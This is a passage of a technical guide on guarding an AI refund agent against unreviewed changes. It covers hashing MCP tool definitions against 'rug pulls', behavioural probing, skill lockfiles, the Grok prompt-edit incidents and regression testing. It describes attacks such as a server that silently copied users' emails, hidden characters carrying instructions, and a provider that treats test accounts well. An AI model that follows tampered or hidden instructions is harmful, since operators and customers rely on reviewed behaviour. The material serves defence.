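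3. Compute a hash of the name, description and input schema together.
4. When an engineer approves the tool, store the hash and the full text in a lockfile.
5. Repeat the first three steps every time the harness fetches the list, and compare the new hashes with the stored ones.
6. If a hash differs, or a tool has appeared or disappeared, block the affected tool before the new text reaches the model, and show an engineer the old and new versions.

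For `issue_refund`, the normalized text is a single line:

```json
{"description":"Pay money back for one order. Call get_order first.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"description":"Amount in dollars","type":"number"},"order_id":{"type":"string"}},"required":["order_id","amount"],"type":"object"},"name":"issue_refund"}
```

Suppose the firm that makes the order software shortens the description to "Pay money back for one order." The hash no longer matches, so the harness blocks the tool and passes refund requests to staff. The engineer compares the two versions and sees that the instruction to call `get_order` first is gone. Because that instruction guards against overpayment, the engineer can add it to the shop's own system prompt, test the agent, and then approve the new text.

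If the firm had instead written "Refund one order. Call get_order first.", the alarm would have been the same, even though that change is harmless. A changed hash shows that the text differs but not how, so the lockfile needs the full text as well.

Several free tools carry out parts of this procedure. mcpseal writes the hashes to a lockfile and runs as a proxy between the client and its servers. It checks every definition a server sends, blocks any that don't match, and shows the old and new descriptions. The user can then approve the new one. Vercel's *ai@7.0.19*, a 2026 release of a popular toolkit for building agents, added one function that hashes definitions and another that reports differences. Developers still have to store the hashes and decide what to do about a mismatch. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and servers, also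 defines a hash of each tool's description and schema for detecting rug pulls.

These tools hash slightly different fields. Vercel includes the title, which mcpseal doesn't list. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a definition include an output schema and annotations, which are notes on how the tool behaves. If the output schema of `get_order` changed its note on the price from "in dollars" to "in cents", a hash of the name, description and input schema would stay the same. Hashing every field that the model or the harness uses is safer.

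If the harness keeps a tool list for five minutes, it can go on using an approved definition for up to five minutes after the server has switched to a new one. An agent that issues a thousand refunds a day would issue three or four in that time. The harness can eliminate most of this delay by fetching the list again just before it calls a tool that spends money.

Another approach is to keep a fixed copy of the tool definitions in the agent's own code. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* describes a program that makes this copy, which stays the same until a developer generates it again. A description rewritten on the server then can't reach the model. But if the firm switched to cents and updated its description to say so, the agent wouldn't see the update and would keep sending 45. The shop should still fetch the live definition and compare it with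 the copy, even if the model sees only the copy.

### Telling routine releases from suspicious changes

Most alarms will come from ordinary maintenance. In an example from trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a developer updates a server package from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, and the maintainer has reworded three tool descriptions in the new version. All three hashes change, as they would in a rug pull. The article advises against suppressing such alarms and suggests handling them separately from changes that arrive without a new version number.

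An operator who runs the server as a local package can combine the two pieces of information:

| Version | Definition | Most likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change, or a change the definition doesn't show | Continue, and replay test calls from time to time |
| New | Changed | A routine release | Read the differences and run the regression suite before approving |
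| New | Same | A change in the code only | Keep the old version until the new one has passed the tests |
| Same | Changed | A fault, a server that builds its descriptions while running, or an attack | Block the tool and ask the publisher |

An engineer can use the version number to decide what to look at first, but it doesn't show that a release is safe, because the publisher chooses it. The malicious line of code in postmark-mcp came in a release with an ordinary new version number and probably no change to the tool definitions. The number is even less informative for a remote server, because the shop can't inspect the package the server runs.

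Some false alarms occur without a new release. A description that contains today's date will fail the comparison every day. The list of tools can also grow when the shop grants its agent new permissions, because servers may show only the tools an account is allowed to use. The date problem needs a fix from the publisher or an exception for the date alone, since dropping the whole description from the hash would remove most of the protection.

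The number of alarms should be manageable for an agent with a few tools. The trackr.live article counts only a handful of tool lists per session, and the descriptions in registry entries seldom change.

### Signed and versioned definitions

MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity with cryptography. Clients trust a web address or a local path, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol. Tool definitions also have no version field. ETDI, an extension that Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, would add both a signature and a version.

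The publisher of a tool would write a definition containing the tool's description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and sign the whole definition with a private key. The client would check the signature with the publisher's public key and reject the tool if it doesn't match. It would then look up the last approved version and ask for approval again if the version number is higher. If the number is the same but the content has changed, the client would log possible tampering and ask for approval again. The operator would decide in advance what happens when a server offers a version older than the approved one. Blocking it is usually sensible, because the older version may have a security hole that the newer one fixed.

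A signature would stop someone who breaks into the order software firm's server without the signing key, but it would not stop the key's owner from signing a harmful update. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the fifteen versions before it.

ETDI may also fail to stop the attack that Bhatt and colleagues use to introduce rug pulls. In their example, a user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider alters the server code, without changing the tool's name or version, so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information. If the definition stays the same too, the signature is still valid and the hash still matches. ETDI would then stop the attack only if something on the user's machine enforced the declared permissions and blocked access to the documents.

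The proposal offers a partial remedy: it lets a tool's definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests that the program behind the tool accepts. If the firm changed "dollars" to "cents" in the contract, the hash would change and the shop would have to approve the tool again. A change to the code alone would leave the hash the same, so the shop would not have to approve the tool again.

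Bhatt and colleagues published working code to show that the scheme is feasible. The current specification hasn't adopted ETDI, so the shop can use it only if the order software firm also implements it. The shop can hash definitions now without the firm's help.

### Comparing what a tool does

Hashing `issue_refund`'s definition can't detect that the firm's program has started to read `amount` as cents. The tool's name, description and schema haven't changed, so the normalized line and its hash haven't either.

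Chen and colleagues tested whether they could use a definition hash to pick out a trusted tool among impostors that had the same definition but behaved differently. They picked the right tool about half the time with one impostor and one time in ten with eight, about as often as they would have by guessing.

ProbeID, a method published in October 2026, identifies a tool by its responses. When an operator approves a tool, ProbeID generates test calls, or probes, that fit the tool's input schema. It tries extreme values, each permitted option, and calls with and without the optional fields. It records up to 512 calls and their responses. To check the tool later, it resends a random selection of those calls and compares the new responses with the recorded ones.

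Before comparing responses, ProbeID removes fields that normally differ from call to call, such as timestamps and request numbers. It then gives each pair a distance between 0 (identical) and 1, and averages the distances. The stricter of its two variants counts any difference as 1, while the other assigns a smaller distance when responses mostly agree.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how many probes are enough. They considered a client that has to find the trusted tool among *N* candidates with identical definitions. The margin γ is how much further a wrong tool's responses lie from the recorded ones, on average, than the right tool's do. If the probes are random and independent, and the right tool is among the candidates, the client picks it with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the number of probes *m* satisfies

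m > (2 / γ²) · ln(2N / δ)

For a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and an accepted error of 5%, the first factor is 2 / 0.25 = 8 and the second is ln(18 / 0.05) = ln 360, or about 5.89. Their product is about 47.1, so 48 probes are enough.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random values is likely to be from its true value. The client can only choose wrongly if at least one candidate's average is off by half the margin γ or more. For one candidate and m probes, the probability of this is at most 2 · exp(−2m(γ/2)²). With 48 probes and nine candidates, the probability of a wrong choice is therefore at most 18 · exp(−6), or 4.5%. With 47 probes, the bound would be just over 5%.

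Adding candidates barely raises the number of probes each one needs, but reducing the margin raises it a lot. Ninety candidates would need 66 probes each, while nine candidates with a margin of 0.1 would need 1,178 each.

The shop has a simpler problem, since only one server claims to be the order software firm's and there is nothing to rank. ProbeID instead compares the average distance with a threshold that depends on the number of probes. For a tool that normally repeats its responses exactly, the threshold for 48 probes is about 0.2. The check will catch a changed tool at least 95% of the time if the tool's true distance from the recorded responses exceeds about 0.4. With a single probe, the threshold is higher than 1, so every tool passes.

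### What replaying calls caught

Chen and colleagues tested the method with an agent on 16 tasks that needed calculators and unit converters. They secretly replaced the servers with versions that kept the same names and definitions but returned some wrong values. To find out which values were wrong, they repeated each of the agent's calls on the genuine server.

| | Without checks | With ProbeID |
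|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | 0 | 102 |

The task counts were the same in all three repetitions, and ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were genuine. But the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

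The agent appeared to complete every task whether or not the values were wrong, so an operator who looked only at the benchmark's success rate would have seen no problem.

All the wrong values that got past the check came from two tools. One computed determinants of stored tables of numbers, but the probes were for tables that didn't exist, so the genuine server and the altered one both replied that the tables couldn't be found. The other tool took a complicated list of conversions, and the program could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which used an altered conversion. More probes of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

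The checks also needed about 500 extra calls per verdict. The stricter variant, using at most 32 probes per check, made about 8,400 test calls, compared with 126,000 for the other variant, and left eight tasks with wrong values. The stricter variant suits tools such as calculators that always give the same response to the same call. For tools whose responses vary, partial credit or a statistical comparison works better.

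For a census of real tools, Chen and colleagues pinned 16 published servers to exact versions and repeated the same calls to their 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation, although no recorded server version had changed:

- Three belonged to a weather server, and their responses changed with the weather.
- One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the original responses was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55. The logs point to the online service that the tool queries.
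- Three changed when the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions. The servers depended on a validation library, but allowed any release within a range of two major versions, and the new release worded its error messages differently.

None of these changes looks malicious, and the three weather tools were working as intended. The other four show that a tool can change while its version number stays the same. The operator of a local server can prevent the reinstallation problem with a lockfile that covers the server and its dependencies, but a lockfile cannot keep an online service's content from changing.

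The census also shows that a formal check would have missed most of these changes. When Chen and colleagues applied the stricter variant to the final round, it flagged only three of the seven. Three of the four it missed had just one recorded probe, too few to trigger an alarm. It also flagged one tool that had only timed out. A list of differences for an engineer to read would have caught more changes, but it would also have included routine ones, such as changes in the weather, every time.

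### Changes that a replay can't show

ProbeID checks only a tool's responses. If postmark-mcp confirmed each email as usual while copying it to the attacker, its responses would have been identical before and after version 1.0.16. ProbeID also uses the recorded responses as its baseline, so if a tool was already malicious when it was approved, ProbeID will keep accepting it as long as its behavior stays the same.

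A change that affects few inputs can also go undetected. In a separate test, 14 of 22 tools altered to give wrong responses to one input in twenty still passed the full set of probes. If the firm's new code mishandled only orders in a foreign currency, the shop would catch the error only if its test orders included one.

The cleaning step can hide changes too. ProbeID ignores any field named `date`, because dates often change for harmless reasons. The refund policy depends on the delivery date, so if the order record stored it in a field named `date`, the shop would have to remove `date` from the list of ignored fields.

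Some tools are unsafe to test on the live system, because replaying `issue_refund` would pay out money and replaying an email tool would send emails. Chen and colleagues limit probes to tools that only read data and to sandboxes, which are separate copies where calls have no real effect. The sandbox has to start from the same state each time. In one of their experiments, a tool added a number to a running total on every call, so even the genuine tool never matched its own record. When each check used a fresh copy, ProbeID identified the tool in all 30 trials.

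The order software firm's sandbox might not run the same code as its live system. A dishonest provider could also recognize a test account and treat it well. These experiments didn't test that case, because their impostors made no attempt to tell test calls from real ones.

| Change | Definition hash | Pinned version of a local server | Replayed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new instruction in a description | Detects it | Usually prevents it | Miss it |
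| Dollars become cents in the code | Misses it | Prevents it | Detect it if the response or the test account shows the amount paid |
| A hidden copy of every email | Misses it | Prevents it until the next update | Miss it |
| A new release of an unpinned library | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it if responses change |
| New content from an online service | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it, along with harmless updates |

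Besides hashing the definitions and replaying test calls, the shop should compare the agent's log with the payment provider's statement every day. If the log shows $45 and the statement shows $0.45, the shop will find the mistake within a day, even if the test account still runs the old code. Detecting hidden copies of emails requires a similar check against a record kept outside the tool, such as the mail service's list of recipients.

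## Controlling changes to skills and system prompts

The shop's customer service department can publish a new version of the refund skill at any time. Other instructions come from outside the shop, including those the harness maker puts in the system prompt. The shop can usually hold back a new version of a skill until someone approves it. Plugins take more work to hold back, and the instructions inside a harness are the hardest to control.

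Approving an edit to a skill is also harder than noticing it. A skill may contain pages of prose, several scripts, and instructions to use other skills that change separately. By comparison, the definition of the `issue_refund` tool is a few lines long and has a schema.

### Where the instructions come from

People install a skill by copying its folder from a repository, often with an installer program. A plugin is a bundle that can contain several skills, MCP servers, and hooks, which are commands the harness runs at set moments. Marketplaces are catalogs of plugins. A rule file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions for one project, and the harness reads it when work begins. The harness also has its own system prompt and may insert short reminders later in the conversation.

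| Source of instructions | Can the operator see a new version first? | Can the operator keep the old one? | Can the operator refuse the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill copied from a repository | Yes, in the repository | Yes, by commit | Yes, by not running the update |
| Plugin with automatic updates | Only by checking its source; the notice comes afterwards | Yes, through the catalog entry | Yes, by turning automatic updates off |
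| Rule file in the operator's own repository | Yes, as a diff | Yes | Yes, by not merging the change |
| Prompt in a harness on the operator's machine | Sometimes | Usually, by keeping the old harness | Only by refusing the whole harness update |
| Prompt in a harness the provider runs | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

If the user names no version, GitHub's installer for skills, `gh skill`, takes the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the current state of the default branch, according to GitHub's *gh skill install*. The `--pin` option ties the skill to a tag or commit, and later updates skip that skill. GitHub (2026) recommends a commit for "maximum reproducibility". A repository's owner can often move a tag to different content, whereas a commit's identifier depends on its content.

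### Plugins that update themselves

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, updates some plugins without user approval. Automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. Shortly after a session starts, Claude Code downloads new versions of the plugins from any marketplace with automatic updates on. The running session keeps the old version, and the user sees a notice that the plugin has been updated. The next session loads the new version even if nobody has read it, and if the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to see the notice.

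Users can turn off automatic updates for a single marketplace, or use the `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` setting to turn off all automatic updates, including those for Claude Code itself. Administrators can turn on automatic updates for everyone who uses their company's own marketplace. Before installing a plugin, users can see a list of the skills, hooks and servers it will add. Anthropic warns that it doesn't control what plugins contain and can't verify that they work as intended.

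A catalog's owner can pin a plugin by naming an exact commit in its entry, which Claude Code then installs. Anthropic explains that users can tie the catalog to a branch or tag but not to a commit, so the owner can still change the entry to a newer commit. An entry for an npm package may instead give a range of versions, and another type of entry runs a command to regenerate the plugin in every session.

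A company can avoid depending on someone else's catalog by creating its own marketplace and listing each plugin with the commit it has approved. If the shop ran the refund agent on Claude Code with its own marketplace, customer service could keep editing the skill in its own repository, and the agent would get a new version only after an engineer changed the commit in the catalog.

### Instructions inside the harness

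Companies differ in how much of a harness's prompt they publish. OpenAI's Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can read its prompt and compare it across releases. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps, but has said in its documentation that it does not publish Claude Code's internal prompt.

An operator who runs the harness on its own machine can still see what the harness sends, because the full text has to leave that machine to reach the endpoint. The shop can record one complete request for a fixed test customer, remove the parts that normally vary, such as the date, and save the rest. After each harness update, it can repeat this and compare the results. The comparison would show new text such as the word-limit line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in the spring of 2026. Detecting reminders that appear only late in a conversation requires a longer test.

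If the shop dislikes a new line, it can stay on the old harness release, but it misses the new release's security fixes. It may be able to add an instruction that counteracts the line, though two conflicting instructions can produce erratic results. If a provider runs the harness on its own servers, the shop can't record the request and has to rely on the changelog and its own tests.

### Why a small edit is hard to judge

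Jiang and colleagues point out that a skill has no schema like a tool's, so it has to be judged by whether the outcome is correct and safe. If customer service deletes the $200 limit from the refund skill, the file is still valid and every call to `issue_refund` still has the right form.

One sentence can also affect many decisions. If someone adds "Be generous with customers who are upset" to the refund skill, the agent might accept claims after the deadline, stop asking for photographs or approve amounts it used to refer to staff. Or it might only apologize more. A careful reader can list these possibilities but can't tell which will happen with a particular model.

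Well-written instructions don't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The self-written skills contained wrong or overly specific rules, which can look reasonable when read.

A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md will also miss some changes. *VCE-Skill* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' edits to public skills with edits from methods that improve skills automatically. In one task area, 372 of 400 automatic edits affected the instructions. The developers' edits were spread more widely, over scripts, configuration and other files.

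### What skills bring with them

A skill's text may tell the agent to use another skill, install a software package or call an online service. Each of these can change while the skill stays the same. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such dependencies are. In June 2026 they downloaded 1,434,046 public skills, about 87% of those listed in the catalog SkillsMP. Their program looks for dependencies in each skill's header, prose and scripts, then follows references to other skills and searches those too.

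| What the skill uses directly | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Another skill | 8.9% |
| A software package | 15.5% |
| An external service | 22.3% |
| At least one of these | 36.6% |

Only 1.4% of skills had a header field for declaring dependencies, and 20.1% stated a version. About 59% shared their name with at least one other skill, and nearly all of these differed in content from their namesakes. An instruction to "use the returns skill" could therefore refer to different skills on different machines.

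A skill can indirectly depend on many packages that it doesn't name. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 names three other skills and no packages, but its references lead to 1,754 packages. Such cases are rare, and the median was one indirect dependency for every two direct ones. Still, 22% of the skills with dependencies acquired packages only through other skills, so someone who read just the top skill would not have known about them.

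This matters most after an attack. The search found 3,413 skills that depended on axios, a widely used package that attackers had compromised, 3,345 of them only through another skill. Jia and colleagues traced the problem to installation instructions that gave no version number, so the agent would install whatever version was offered that day. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, the server that secretly copied its users' emails.

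The program's results look fairly reliable for direct dependencies. On 500 skills that two researchers had labeled by hand, it found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct. The long chains are less certain because the hand-labeled chains were at most five levels deep and the program sometimes had to match skills by similar names. It also counted optional dependencies, so an agent may never install many of the 1,754 packages. Because the study used one snapshot of public skills, it shows how much could change without the skill's owner knowing, but not how often such changes happened.

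### A lockfile for the refund skill

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes a lockfile format called `skill-lock.json`. Suppose the refund skill relies on a second skill, `return-labels`, for goods that customers have to send back. The shop's lockfile might look like this, with the hashes shortened from their full 64 characters:

```json
{
  "lockfile_version": "1.0.0",
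  "generated_at": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "generated_by": "skillfortify 0.1.0",
  "skills": {
    "refund-policy": {
      "version": "2.3.0",
      "format": "claude",
      "hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
      "capabilities": [],
      "trust_score": 0.84,
      "dependencies": {"return-labels": "1.4.0"},
      "analysis": {"status": "clean", "findings_count": 0}
    },
    "return-labels": {
      "version": "1.4.0",
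      "format": "claude",
      "hash": "sha256:b90d...",
      "capabilities": ["net_access"],
      "dependencies": {}
    }
  },
  "integrity": "sha256:e25a..."
}
```

The `format` field records which kind of skill this is. The `capabilities` field lists what the skill may do, such as read files or use the network. Bhardwaj's installer refuses any version that needs more than the operator allows, so it could block an update that added a script for sending order data elsewhere. The `dependencies` field should give exact versions. Bhardwaj's example gives a range, which is safe only because the skill it depends on has its own entry with a version and hash.

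`analysis` records the result of a scan for dangerous code. The scanner had no false alarms on a benchmark of 540 skills and found about 93% of the malicious ones, but Bhardwaj had generated those skills around known attack patterns. An edit that shortens a refund deadline adds no dangerous code and needs no new capability, so the scanner would presumably not flag it.

The trust score combines four ratings between 0 and 1:

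T = 0.3 · provenance + 0.3 · behavior + 0.2 · community + 0.2 · history

A signed skill with a clean scan, a clean history and few users might score 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.84. By default, the score then halves about every 69 days without an update. That makes some sense for software, which needs security fixes. But the score of a refund policy left unchanged for a year would fall to 0.02 or less, even though the shop would want the policy to stay the same. The shop can leave out this optional field.

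### What the hash guarantees

If the hash still matches when the harness loads the skill, the hashed files are byte-for-byte the same as the ones the shop approved. A match doesn't cover files left out of the hash. Bhardwaj's field description refers to the skill file, which could exclude scripts in the same folder, so it is better to hash the whole folder. Even then, the hash doesn't cover material that the agent fetches while it works. If SKILL.md includes an instruction to check the list of excluded products on an internal web page, someone can edit that page without changing the hash. Copying the list into the skill's folder solves this, but the shop then needs a new release whenever the list changes.

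A matching hash also doesn't show that the instructions are sensible or that a new model will interpret them as the old one did. And it doesn't protect against someone who can edit both the skill and the lockfile, since that person can replace the hashes. Bhardwaj's first version has no digital signatures, so the shop has to restrict who can change the lockfile.

Current installers already implement parts of this, in several incompatible formats:

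| Tool | What it records | How a new version gets in |
|---|---|---|
| `gh skill` | Repository, tag or branch, and folder hash, written into SKILL.md | Someone runs the update, which skips pinned skills |
| Microsoft's Agent Package Manager (APM) | Exact commits and content hashes, in a lockfile | Someone runs the update and confirms it |
| Astro's rosie | Commit and a mark, "pin" or "auto", in a lockfile | The update command moves "auto" skills to the latest tagged version |
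| agentskills-cli | Source, path and a hash of the whole folder, in a lockfile | Someone runs the update |

According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the `gh skill` update check compares the folder hash stored in SKILL.md with the repository. This detects a new version upstream but would not detect edits to the installed copy. agentskills-cli, which uses the same format as Vercel's skill installer, hashes the files on disk, so an automated check can detect such edits. The lockfile described in Astro's *docs/lockfile* has one line per skill, which makes changes easy to read.

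APM comes closest to what the shop needs. Microsoft's *Portable by manifest* describes one lockfile for skills, prompts, rule files, plugins and MCP servers. During installation, APM also scans for hidden characters, which can carry instructions that a human reviewer doesn't see. According to Microsoft's *Lockfile specification*, the `--frozen` option prevents the installer from rewriting the lockfile and makes it fail if a pin is missing. The production system should always use that option, so that only a reviewed change to the lockfile can bring in a new skill. The format may still change, because Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1* is a draft that doesn't guarantee backward compatibility before version 1.0.

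### Three changes to Grok's instructions

The best-known failures of prompt control happened at xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. Most details come from xAI's own statements.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

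The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. TechCrunch reported one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. The replies had apparently stopped by the next day, according to the Associated Press. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts and made an unauthorized edit directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

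Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said on July 12 that a code update on the night of July 7 had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Among other things, the instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. The company apologized and said the underlying model was not the cause. It removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

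Publishing the prompts let outsiders see some changes. The Verge reported that xAI had added a line to the public prompt just before the July incident telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and had deleted the line on July 8. But xAI blamed instructions that had come in through the program's code, which someone reviewing only the prompt file would probably have missed. The refund shop should therefore compare the complete text that reaches the model as well as the files the harness builds it from.

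### Approving an edit

Suppose customer service proposes this change to the refund skill:

```diff
- Refund damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery.
+ Refund damaged goods in full within 14 days of delivery.
+ Be generous with customers who are upset.
```

The shop could handle it as follows:

1. **Produce a readable diff.** Customer service writes one sentence per line, so that the diff shows which sentence changed and not a whole paragraph. The diff covers every file in the folder and the lockfile. Teams that use APM can review lockfile changes in the same place as code changes, as GitHub's *APM Dependencies* describes.
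2. **State the purpose of each change.** *VCE-Skill* breaks a diff down into the component affected, the operation and the intent, which also works as a form for people to fill in. For the first edit, the intent might be "match the new returns policy from January 1". If nobody can say what the second edit should change, it isn't ready.
3. **Name an approver.** The head of customer service confirms that the policy is right, and an engineer confirms that the agent can follow it. Neither should have written the edit. The repository should enforce this, since xAI had a review process in May and someone got around it.
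4. **Make one change at a time.** The new deadline and the line about generosity go in separately. xAI had to experiment with its instructions after the July incident to find out which lines were responsible.
5. **Run the tests.** The engineer runs the regression suite on the old and new versions and keeps the old one if the results are worse. The tests must include cases that the edit should affect. The cracked kettle arrived nine days before the complaint, so the agent should refund it under either deadline. An order delivered 20 days ago would show whether the agent applies the new one.
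6. **Update the lockfile.** The production system installs the approved version and compares its hash each time it starts.

This is too much work for a corrected typo, and people will look for ways around a procedure that wastes their time. An edit that isn't meant to change any decision needs only one approver and a short automated test. The test is still worthwhile because the author can be wrong about what the edit will change.

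Urgent edits also need a quick way to get approved. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle that catches fire, the shop can't wait a week to change its refund rules. One person on call could approve the edit after a short test, with a full review on the next working day. If a mistake in the instructions could do more harm than a wrong deadline would, it is safer to stop automatic refunds for the product and send those customers to staff until the new instructions have passed the tests.

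## Testing behavior before accepting an update

The shop can hold back most updates, but it eventually has to decide which to accept. To do that, it runs its regression suite, a fixed set of tasks, on the old and new versions and compares the results.

That comparison is easy to misread. An update can raise the average score and still break tasks that used to work. An unchanged agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A badly chosen set of tasks can make a change in how a model tends to answer look like a severe loss of ability, as happened in a well-known 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions. Several newer studies offer better methods, but most of them tested models on single answers, not agents carrying out tasks.

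### Choosing the tasks

The best source of tasks is the agent's own log. The shop can draw a random sample of last quarter's refund requests, remove customers' personal details, and have an employee write down the right outcome for each. Most of these will be easy, so the shop should add cases that are rare but expensive to get wrong, such as amounts just above $200 or orders delivered 31 days ago. Every real failure should also become a task. If the agent once issued a refund twice because the first call to `issue_refund` timed out, a test with a simulated timeout will catch the same fault in later versions.

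| Task | Origin | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle, $45, delivered 9 days ago | Ordinary request | One refund of $45 |
| Same kettle, delivered 31 days ago | Edge of the policy | No refund, and an explanation |
| Broken coffee machine, $260 | Edge of the policy | No payment, case passed to staff |
| Customer keeps pressing after a correct refusal | Known weakness of such agents | No refund |
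| First refund call times out but goes through | Past failure | One refund, not two |

The suite needs claims that the agent should refuse as well as claims it should pay. If every claim were valid, an agent that paid them all would score 100%.

Each run has to start from the same state, so the shop needs a test copy of the order system that it can reset. It also has to control the date, because the kettle delivered nine days ago will fall outside the 30 days next month unless the shop moves the delivery date forward in the test data. Replaying recorded tool results takes less work, but a recording has no result for a call that the old agent never made. If a language model plays the customer, the shop should pin that model too.

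People who adjust a prompt until it passes the test suite may end up with one that works only on that suite. The shop can guard against this by setting aside a quarter of the tasks and running them only before the final decision.

### Checking what the agent did

The first check should be on the end state, because an agent can promise a refund without issuing one. For the cracked kettle, the test payment account should show exactly one refund of $45 for order A173.

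The next check covers the tool calls. The agent should call `get_order` before `issue_refund` and should not touch other orders. Testing a few such rules is better than requiring the exact sequence of calls from the old version, because a new model may look up an order twice without doing any harm.

Other programs may read the agent's output, so the suite should also check its format. It should count correct and incorrect refusals separately, because a new safety filter could block legitimate requests. It should also record tokens, tool calls and time, because an agent that settles every refund correctly may still be a bad replacement if it uses three times as many tokens.

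Ordinary code can do most of this grading. It is harder to check whether a reply explains a refusal clearly, and many teams use a language model for that. The grader can change too. If it runs on an alias and becomes stricter in March, the agent's score will fall that month even though the agent is the same. The shop should pin the grader's model and instructions, save every reply it grades, and grade replies from the agent's old and new versions together. It should also keep a hundred or so replies that staff have graded by hand and have the grader regrade them periodically. If its agreement with the staff falls, the grader has changed. When the grader's model is retired, the shop can have the successor regrade the saved replies so that scores stay comparable.

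Even a simple grader can create a false regression. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. They counted 99.5% of the March 2023 version's responses as following the instruction, but only 0.5% of the June version's. The June version used the brackets but wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter. This would break a program that expects lower case, but a human would read both answers the same way.

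### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

That study compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task. Its most famous result was a drop in GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers. The drop was from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the paper, and from 84.0% to 51.1% in the last version, from October 2023.

The models' answers were no different. The first test set contained 500 numbers, all prime, and the researchers later added 500 composite numbers.

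| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 488 (97.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| 500 composites | 352 (70.4%) | 499 (99.8%) |
| All 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 511 (51.1%) |

The June version called almost every number composite, which looks like a total loss of ability on a test made only of primes but scores about the same as random guessing on the balanced test. A refund suite made only of valid claims would have the same flaw, because an agent that had become more cautious would appear broken.

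Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had pointed out the missing composite numbers soon after the paper's first version appeared. They ran their own test with 500 composites and reported the results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so they concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

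Two reasonable test sets gave opposite impressions of the March version because they contained different kinds of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. In the later test, Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30, and the March version got 352 right. It could identify a number with an easy factor, such as 16,450, which is even, but it apparently guessed when there was no easy factor.

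The critics' broader objection was that the study showed a change in behavior, not ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheaper and changes how the model responds to a given prompt. The study's data fit this explanation. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, and its accuracy was 24 points higher than without that instruction. The June version wrote about four characters, and the instruction did not improve its accuracy.

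However, anyone who used those prompts still got worse results. In another test, GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a short range, which takes repeated arithmetic and is harder to guess. The March version scored 27.0% without the step-by-step instruction and 83.6% with it, so writing out the steps evidently helped. The June version scored only 35.2% with the instruction. AI as Normal Technology concedes that knowing an ability still exists is little comfort to users whose old prompts no longer bring it out.

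The distinction affects what the shop should do after a failed test. If the new model has only stopped looking up orders without being told to, an extra line in the system prompt may fix it. If the model can't apply the refund policy under any wording, the shop should reject the model. In their slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list prompt sensitivity first among three hard problems in evaluating language models. The shop can reduce that problem by writing each customer request in several ways.

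### How formatting changed the code result

The study's code test had a similar weakness. The researchers gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4, asked for code only, and sent the output straight to an automatic judge. The March version passed 26 (52%) and the June version five (10%). The judge couldn't run the June version's code because it was wrapped in Markdown fences, the lines of three backticks that make code display neatly in a chat window. After the researchers removed all text that wasn't code, the June version passed 35 problems (70%) and the March version still passed 26.

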